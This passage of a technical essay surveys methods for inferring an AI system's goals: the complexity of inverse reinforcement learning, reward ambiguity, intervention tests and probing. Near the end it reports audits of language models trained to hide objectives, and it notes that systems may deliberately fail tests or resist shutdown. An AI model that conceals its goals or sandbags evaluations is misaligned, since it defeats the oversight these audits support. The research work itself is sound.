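Goal inference doesn't require solving these problems, because we only have to predict what the observed system will do, not what it ideally should do. The system can't solve them either, so it uses some kind of shortcut to choose its actions in a limited time. The simulations can still take a long time. If the system thinks for one second per decision, simulating 100 decisions for each of 10,700 goals takes about 12 days. We would also have to know which shortcuts the system uses, which means making an assumption about its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't justify such an assumption.

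### Several goals at once

People often pursue more than one goal at a time. If a person may or may not have each of 40 goals, there are 2^40 possible combinations, as many as there were rewards in CliffWorld.

In Bayesian inverse planning, a psychological model of goal inference, an observer works out the most probable goal from someone's actions. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues analysed how hard this is to compute in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. The inference takes polynomial time if the person has one goal at a time, even if that goal changes or is one of a series of subgoals that serve a larger goal. If the person can have any number of goals at once, finding the most probable combination is NP-hard.

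The proof turns 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a goal inference problem. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is false". For each variable, Blokpoel and colleagues create a goal that the person either has or doesn't have, and for each condition, an action that the person takes only if the condition holds. The observer sees the person take every action. A combination of goals explains this only if it solves the puzzle, so a fast method for inferring the goals would also be a fast method for solving 3SAT.

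A later paper, *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (2013) by Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, looked for restrictions that make the problem easier. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarise the results. The inference stays hard if there are few observed actions, few actions to choose from and few possible values for each goal. It also stays hard if there are few observed actions, few actions to choose from and few goals, but each goal can take many values.

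Two combinations of restrictions make the search tractable. In the first, the person has few goals and each goal has few possible values, so the observer can check every combination of values. Ten goals that are each present or absent give only 1,024 combinations. In the second, each goal has few possible values and the best explanation is highly probable. Only a few explanations can be highly probable at once (at most two can have a probability of 0.4 or more, for example), so an algorithm can discard most of the others early.

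The second result is encouraging for systems that openly pursue one dominant goal, but it helps little when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when we would most want a search.

### The cost of data

A search also needs to know how the system behaves and how the environment responds. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many samples it takes to learn both. Their target was the whole set of reward functions that would make the system's policy optimal. They allowed the observer to choose any state and action and see what happens next. Even so, in the worst case the number of samples has to be at least of the order of

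H³ × S × A × (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

for a run of H steps, S states, A actions, an error of ε and a probability of failure δ. Halving the error requires four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the run requires eight times as many. Doubling the number of states requires almost four times as many once there are many states.

These numbers are large, but they grow polynomially. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) gives algorithms for learning from fixed recordings and from direct interaction that need only polynomially many samples and polynomial time. This doesn't conflict with the monkey example, because the algorithms estimate the set of rewards that fit and don't have to find the simplest one. More data makes the estimated set more accurate, but even a perfect estimate could contain many goals.

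S is also a count of individual states, so for an environment with a compact description, the number of samples can be exponential in the length of that description.

Measuring MEG takes additional time because the search also has to run each candidate's policy in the environment. If each run takes a minute, as it might for an agent that operates a computer, a search with 1,000 steps and 100 runs per step would take 69 days. Repeating the search from ten different starting points would take almost two years. Running many copies in parallel would shorten this, if the environment allows it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing MEG may be intractable in high-dimensional settings.

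### Ways to avoid repeated planning

We can sometimes avoid planning by working backwards. Instead of choosing rewards and computing the value of each state, we choose the values first and calculate the rewards from them. If the reward depends only on the state, then

R(state) = V(state) − γ × (the highest expected V that any action leads to)

Suppose the cat's kitchen has a value of 10 and its hall a value of 9, with γ at 0.9. The best move is to go to the kitchen or stay there, so each room's reward is its value minus 0.9 × 10, which gives 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. We get both the goal and its best policy without a backward pass. Xu and Rivera propose something similar for sampling random goals, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also computes rewards from values to speed up its random walk.

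A simple goal rarely has simple values. A reward on one square of CliffWorld gives nearly every other square a different value, depending on its distance from the reward. A search through values therefore can't easily try the simple goals first, which is what reduced the search time from 35 years to 11 seconds. It also requires the probability of every outcome of every action.

When nobody knows those probabilities, methods usually train a policy for each candidate goal by trial and error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this work by starting the training from states that the observed system visited. For example, an agent that has to choose correctly between two doors 20 times in a row, and gets a reward only at the end, may have to try about a million routes if it always starts from the entrance. If we can start it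 at the last pair of doors, it needs at most two attempts to find the right one. We can then move the start back one pair at a time, so the agent learns the whole route in at most 40 attempts, and the saving grows exponentially with the number of doors.

This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which most real environments don't allow. The method also aims to imitate the system, so it doesn't have to work out what the best policy for each reward would do in states the system never visited. Those may be the states where two goals would lead to different behaviour.

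We can also do the planning in advance, using amortised inference. We generate many goals, compute the behaviour that each one leads to, and train a network to predict the goal from the behaviour. Training may take weeks, but the network can then predict a new system's goal in milliseconds. Xu and Rivera's classifier works this way, though it doesn't output a goal. The network can be badly wrong about a goal unlike any in its training data, and its output won't necessarily show the error. We can reduce this risk by using the network only to suggest goals and then planning in full for the most promising ones, but we will still miss any goal it doesn't suggest.

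Some methods, such as GRACE's first stage and the search over logical formulas, are fast because they skip planning. But the matching-door experiment showed that a reward can separate the recordings perfectly without leading to the right behaviour.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in many others

An NP-hardness theorem implies that no fast algorithm can solve *every* case, assuming, as almost everyone does, that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. It doesn't show how common the hard cases are. If one of the monkey's bags contains only nuts, we immediately know that the monkey likes nuts, and we can cross off every other bag that contains them. A few single-item bags may be enough to solve the whole problem.

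People show that goal inference can be fast. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was spelling. The researchers compared these guesses with those of a model that proposes words related to what the person has already built and rejects any that would make the earlier moves irrational. The model was about as accurate as exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of goals, used a fraction of the computation, and predicted people's guesses better than exact inference did. It also reproduced their mistakes when the first few blocks suggested the wrong word.

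This approach is promising because it requires planning only for the proposed goals. But like Michini and How's method, it works poorly for proposing a goal towards which the system has made no recognisable progress. Block-stacking also makes the observer's task much easier, since the goal is always a word.

Zeppi and Blokpoel consider whether human culture makes people's goals easier to infer. According to the "mindshaping" hypothesis, imitation, teaching and social norms make people behave more alike, so observers have fewer possibilities to consider. Zeppi and Blokpoel find that mindshaping could explain some of the restrictions that make inference tractable, but not the limit on how many values each goal can have. Every known tractable case requires that limit, and they know of no cultural process that would produce it. They also point out that settling for an approximate answer doesn't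 necessarily make an intractable problem tractable.

If culture helps people infer each other's goals quickly, we should be careful about using their speed as evidence that a general search is feasible. Training a program in an unusual environment may do nothing to make its behaviour easy for people to interpret.

Kosoy has asked how much computation it takes to evaluate g, her measure of goal-directed intelligence, when we can only query the policy and when we have its program. Both questions appear to be open, even for the worst case.

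The definition suggests that g will be hard to evaluate. To show that a policy has a high g, we need to find a goal and a set of beliefs for which *every* policy that does at least as well is complex. This takes a search over goals and beliefs, and within it a second search to rule out simple rival policies. To show that g is low, we generally have to rule out every combination of goal and beliefs. Problems of the form "is there a goal such that, for every policy…" are often harder than NP-hard problems that need only one search, though this doesn't prove that evaluating g is. The version without limits on computation also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

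Since g can't exceed the complexity of the policy, a short, fast program that reproduces the behaviour proves that g is small, whatever the goal is. There is no comparable shortcut for showing that g is high, because failing to find a simple rival policy doesn't prove that none exists.

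## Testing whether a goal found by search is the right one

A goal found by search may be wrong even if it is short, nontrivial and predicts the system's behaviour almost perfectly, because other reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour. More recordings from the same environment won't show which one is right.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The cat from earlier examples can stay where it is or move between a kitchen and a hall. The table shows two reward functions for it. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

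| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 |
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 |

Under reward A, the cat earns points for every step that ends in the kitchen. Under reward B, it earns points only for arriving there and loses the same number for leaving. Every plan that starts in the hall has the same value under both rewards. For example, going to the kitchen and staying is worth 10, and repeatedly switching rooms is worth about 5.3. Every plan that starts in the kitchen is worth exactly 10 less under B, so the best plan from there is also the same.

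Reward B comes from A by potential shaping. We choose any number Φ for each state, called its potential, and set

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In the table, Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. When we add up the discounted rewards over a run, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the system can't change where it started.

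Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. Besides potential shaping, they describe changes that average to zero over a move's possible outcomes. In CliffWorld, a gust of wind disturbs 30% of moves. Suppose we add 3 to the reward for moving right when there is no gust, and subtract 7 when there is one. The average change is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so the agent has no reason to act differently. If the wind stopped, though, the altered reward would add 3 for every move to the right.

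For a soft-optimal policy with a known β, these two changes and their combinations are the only ones we can't detect from behaviour. If we don't know β, we also can't detect whether the reward has been multiplied by a positive number. A perfectly optimal policy reveals less, since it shows which action is best but not by how much. Recordings of an optimal system also give little information about states it never visits.

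Any of the equivalent rewards will do if we only want to reproduce a system's behaviour in the environment where we observed it. But we usually want to know a system's goal so we can predict what it will do elsewhere, and then the choice of reward can matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on an action's outcome, a reward that fits the first environment perfectly can imply any expected rewards in the parts of a second environment that work differently. Rewards that depend only on the current state or action can't be shifted between outcomes in this way.

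### Watching the system in more than one environment

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. CliffWorld has 160 unknown rewards and 120 independent numbers from the policy. The 40 missing numbers are the long-term values of the squares, because behaviour alone doesn't show how much of an action's appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from where it leads.

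Observing the same system under a second discount rate can separate these two parts. Suppose the cat gets x for the act of choosing the kitchen and y for being there at the start of the next step. It is soft-optimal with β = 1 and chooses the kitchen with probability p. Both rooms offer the same options afterwards, so

log(p / (1 − p)) = x + γ × y

At γ = 0.9 the cat chooses the kitchen 71% of the time, which makes the left side 0.9. A cat that only cares about being in the kitchen (x = 0, y = 1) fits this, and so does one that only enjoys choosing it (x = 0.9, y = 0). At γ = 0.5 the first cat would choose the kitchen 62% of the time, and the second would still choose it 71% of the time. If we observe 62%, the left side is 0.5, and subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4 × y = 0.4, so y = 1 and x = 0.

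An experimenter usually can't change how patient a system is, but ending runs at random has the same effect if the system knows about it. A known deadline can also help. On the last step, being in the kitchen afterwards is worth nothing, so the cat's choice depends only on x. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a deadline determines the whole reward up to a constant, assuming that the reward doesn't change over time and that we know what the system gets at the end.

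They prove a similar result for two discount rates or two environments. The pair has to differ enough that no change to the state values, other than adding a constant, could explain both sets of behaviour. In practice, small differences are risky because they amplify measurement errors. With discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two measurements changes y by 0.025. With rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes y by 1, which is as large as y itself.

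We also have to know the discount rates. If we wrongly assumed that the cat's were 0.8 and 0.6, we would get y = 2 and x = −0.7. These values fit both observations perfectly, and they describe a cat that loves being in the kitchen but dislikes choosing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found the same problem in a toy environment. With demonstrations from two experts, every pair of discount rates had a reward that reproduced their behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With the full set of experts, only the true discount rates had a reward that reproduced the behaviour.

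We can learn more about an agent's goal if we can design its environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates ambiguity that a better experiment can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) for four states are the same goal in different units, so no experiment can distinguish them. A constant reward also fits everything a perfectly optimal agent does. Apart from these ambiguities, an experimenter who can build any environment from the same states and actions can identify the goal using a small number of environments, which grows only logarithmically.

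A simple example shows how a few environments can be enough. Suppose we already know which of a robot's four rooms it likes most and least. We let it choose between one of the other rooms for certain and a gamble that leads to the best room with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If the certain room is worth ⅓, on a scale where the worst room is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the robot takes the gamble only when p is above ⅓. If we set p to the middle of the remaining range each time, each choice halves that range, so we can locate the room's value to within a thousandth in ten environments.

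If we can only choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, and its aim is success on new ones. Earlier work with several environments mostly tried to imitate observed behaviour.

These results assume a system that sees everything relevant, acts optimally and carries its goal unchanged into every new environment. Agents built from language models probably don't meet these conditions, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues. If such an agent behaves strangely in a new environment, it may just be bad at the new task.

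### Tests by intervention

MEG covers only the situations that a system's own policy leads it into, so two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two robots could have policies that differ only at the entrance to a building. One turns left into a maze and makes 100 moves, each the single best of four options. The other turns right into an empty hall with no way back and wanders at random. For the goal of solving the maze, the first robot's moves in the maze score 138.6, while the second robot can score at most 1.4.

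Researchers can intervene to test whether an agent has a particular goal. They change the situation and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as it should if it has that goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this idea into its definition of agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way.

On a dry floor, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse with a fixed reflex to move towards its smell are indistinguishable, because both head for the cheese. Now suppose the floor is so icy that a mouse usually slides to the side opposite the one it aims for. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should then aim away from the cheese, while one with the reflex will keep aiming at it and missing.

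The test also gives a more sensible answer for some simple devices. The thermostat in an earlier example got the highest possible MEG for keeping a room comfortable. If we replace its radiator with an air conditioner, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Its behaviour depends on the temperature but not on how its actions affect the temperature, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

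The test's result depends on what we allow to adapt. An engineer who noticed the cold room would rewire the thermostat, so the thermostat and the engineer together pass the test. Similarly, each optimal policy in CliffWorld is a fixed table of moves that doesn't change if we block the nearest goal square. But if we count the planner that produced the table as part of the system, the planner will compute a route to another goal square. That would favour the wide goal the researchers built in over the narrow one the search seemed to find.

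MacDermott and colleagues point out two other limits of Kenton and colleagues' method. Someone has to label which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, and the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help separate true goals, which should keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, from spurious ones that happen to fit one set of conditions. They leave this to future work.

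Interventions can also give misleading results if the system recognises them as tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that a system with unwanted goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so serves those goals. A goal hypothesis that allows for such behaviour can fit almost any test result, so checking it requires evidence from situations that the system doesn't take for tests.

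### What a fair test of a search needs

The most direct way to check a search is to run it on systems whose goals we already know. In a small MDP, we can choose a goal and compute a policy for it. This is harder with a trained network, because it may learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training. A search that reported this other goal would be correct but would be scored as wrong. The experimenter therefore has to check, by intervening, that the network learned the intended goal.

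The goal found by the search should then predict behaviour in environments that weren't used in the search. These environments have to change what actions lead to, or how much the future matters. New runs in the old environment aren't enough, since rewards A and B for the cat predict those equally well.

The test should also include systems with no goal, such as random walkers, wall-followers and scrambled copies of goal-directed policies. If the search finds a convincing goal in every one of these, then finding one in another system is not evidence that the system has a goal. Xu and Rivera's classifiers gave scrambled taxi policies the same ratings as the originals, a problem that did not show up in the classifiers' accuracy figures.

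Trying many goals makes a lucky fit more likely. If a system acts at random and each goal has a 1% chance of appearing to fit it, a search through 1,000 independent goals is almost certain to find one that does. We can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. For a single goal picked in advance, the probability that random behaviour favours it over the uniform guess by a factor of 100 or more is at most 1%. To keep the same 1% limit for a search through 1,000 goals, we must require a factor of 100,000. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time would need about 60 runs to reach that factor, compared with 24 for a single goal.

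A neural network can represent infinitely many goals, so we can't count them this way. Instead, we can run the whole search on 99 control systems as well. If the real system has no goal and is otherwise like the controls, it has a 1% chance of getting the highest score of the hundred. This test also accounts for any flexibility in the search that nobody thought to count, but its reliability depends on the choice of controls.

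Finally, we need to measure how far the recovered reward is from the planted one. Comparing the numbers directly would penalise harmless differences such as those between A and B. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores potential shaping and positive scaling. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

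C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state we are scoring. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions the researcher chooses, and E is the average over them. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

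With uniform distributions, rewards A and B both become 0.5 for any step that ends in the kitchen and −0.5 for any step that ends in the hall. Their correlation is then 1 and their distance is 0, whereas the correlation between the original numbers is only 0.71. The distance depends on the distributions, so two rewards can differ completely on a transition and still be close if the distributions make that transition very rare.

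MacDermott and colleagues used planted goals and almost random policies as controls in their CliffWorld experiments, but they don't report a test in changed environments or a distance between the learned and planted utilities. Such a test would take little compute in a 40-square grid and could show directly whether the search had found the narrow goal.

### Audits of language models with planted goals

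Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a more elaborate planted-goal test on a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. (Reward models are the networks that score a language model's answers during training.) They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective.

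This second stage left out some of the biases, and the model exploited those too. This makes the planted goal a more convincing explanation of the model's behavior, because a general goal of pleasing reward models predicts that the model would act on biases it had only read about, which a list of separate habits wouldn't predict.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three of them had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to elicit the objective, and used sparse autoencoders (a tool that breaks a network's activations into more interpretable features). The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find the objective.

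The success may not carry over to goals that arise by accident, because the training data contained documents that spelled out the biases. A developer who unintentionally gives a model a goal won't have written documents about it. All four teams examined the same model, which had a hidden objective, so we don't know how often a team would report one in a model that had none.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic later used an AI agent instead of human teams to investigate the same kind of model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

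*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger set of tests, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and don't admit to it when asked. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, which supports the worry about the first audit. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help an investigating agent. The planted behaviours include flattery and secret political loyalties, so many of them are closer to habits than to goals with a precise reward function. The benchmark measures whether an auditor can find something hidden, which is broader and vaguer than recovering a reward.

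EPIC can't calculate a distance when a goal is stated in words. Someone has to judge whether, for example, "wants to please its graders" matches "exploits biases in reward models", and a lenient judge will make any search look better.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

If a system's behaviour fits several goals, its activations may help us choose between them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried this on GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose moves in mazes we discussed earlier. The researchers recorded its activations just before and just after it reasoned about a move. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

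On 11×11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The better probe found between 83% and 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. Its predicted goal position was on average less than two cells off, even on 15×15 grids. Overall accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, perhaps because the model had shifted from processing the layout to choosing its next action.

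A decoded map could help distinguish mistaken beliefs from strange goals, as with the delivery drone that had the wrong map. The researchers therefore computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map.

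The researchers conclude that inaccurate internal maps explain a substantial share of the model's mistakes. This is possible, but the 57.9% needs a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given cell, so many wrong moves would count as optimal even on a map with the goal in a random place. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded maps did, at about 87%. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded maps' score above that, but it also made it easier for a move to count as optimal.

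Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the first move right in 66.5% of cases using activations from after reasoning and 41.5% using those from before, compared with 25% for random guessing. But for the first five moves together, the activations from before reasoning did better, with 7.3% of sequences entirely correct. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but a probe that had only learned that moves often repeat would beat that too. A larger probe didn't do consistently better, which suggests that the probe wasn't simply solving the maze itself.

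Being able to read information from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. To test whether the model did, the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, and only at the parts of the text that described the grid or came right before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect.

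The researchers told the model where to go, labelled that cell "goal" in the probe's training data, and checked whether the probe could find it, so these probes also don't search for an unknown goal. To use them on a system whose goal is unknown, someone would first have to propose what to look for, perhaps by searching the system's behaviour.

### Whether any search can settle the matter

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a single right goal for these tests to find. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be made more specific by adding another condition. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it in less than a certain time. As with the mouse and its cheese, the list of candidate goals never ends, so no search can go through all of them.

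An agent's goal is even harder to confirm when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If the first mouse walks away from it, the second can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell without guessing what the first thinks the second is planning. A model that treats one mouse as the agent and the other as part of the environment will be wrong about both. Models that include each mouse's guesses about the other quickly become too large to compute.

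Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which events count as its own actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. For example, the answer changed when we drew the boundary around both the thermostat and the engineer.

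We can't list every goal, which is the granularity objection, but we don't need a full list to choose between them. Suppose we can think of 20 extra conditions the mouse might care about, such as whether the cheese is fresh or whether it is yellow. They combine into about a million goals. If the mouse behaves consistently and its preference for each condition doesn't depend on the others, 20 experiments are enough, one for each condition. To find out whether it wants this particular piece of cheese, we can swap the piece for another one. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, they are the same goal in Amin and Singh's sense, and we don't need to separate them to predict what the mouse will do.

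Some conditions will always be untested. A mouse that we watch from Monday to Friday might want cheese only on weekdays. A simplicity prior favours "cheese" over "cheese on weekdays", but a test on Saturday could show that the simpler goal is wrong. So the search ranks candidate goals, and later evidence can change the ranking, as it can for hypotheses in other sciences.

Frame-dependence is harder to answer, because we can't use prediction to decide which system to study. But once two observers agree on the boundary, the variables and the test situations, they will get the same prediction scores for the same goals. Neither can make "wants to avoid cheese" predict the behavior of a mouse that keeps finding the cheese after we move it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them in suitable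 settings.

In practice, the reason for asking often determines much of the frame. To learn whether a deployed agent will resist being switched off, a researcher has to study the agent as deployed, including its software and tools, and treat whether it stays on as one of the variables.
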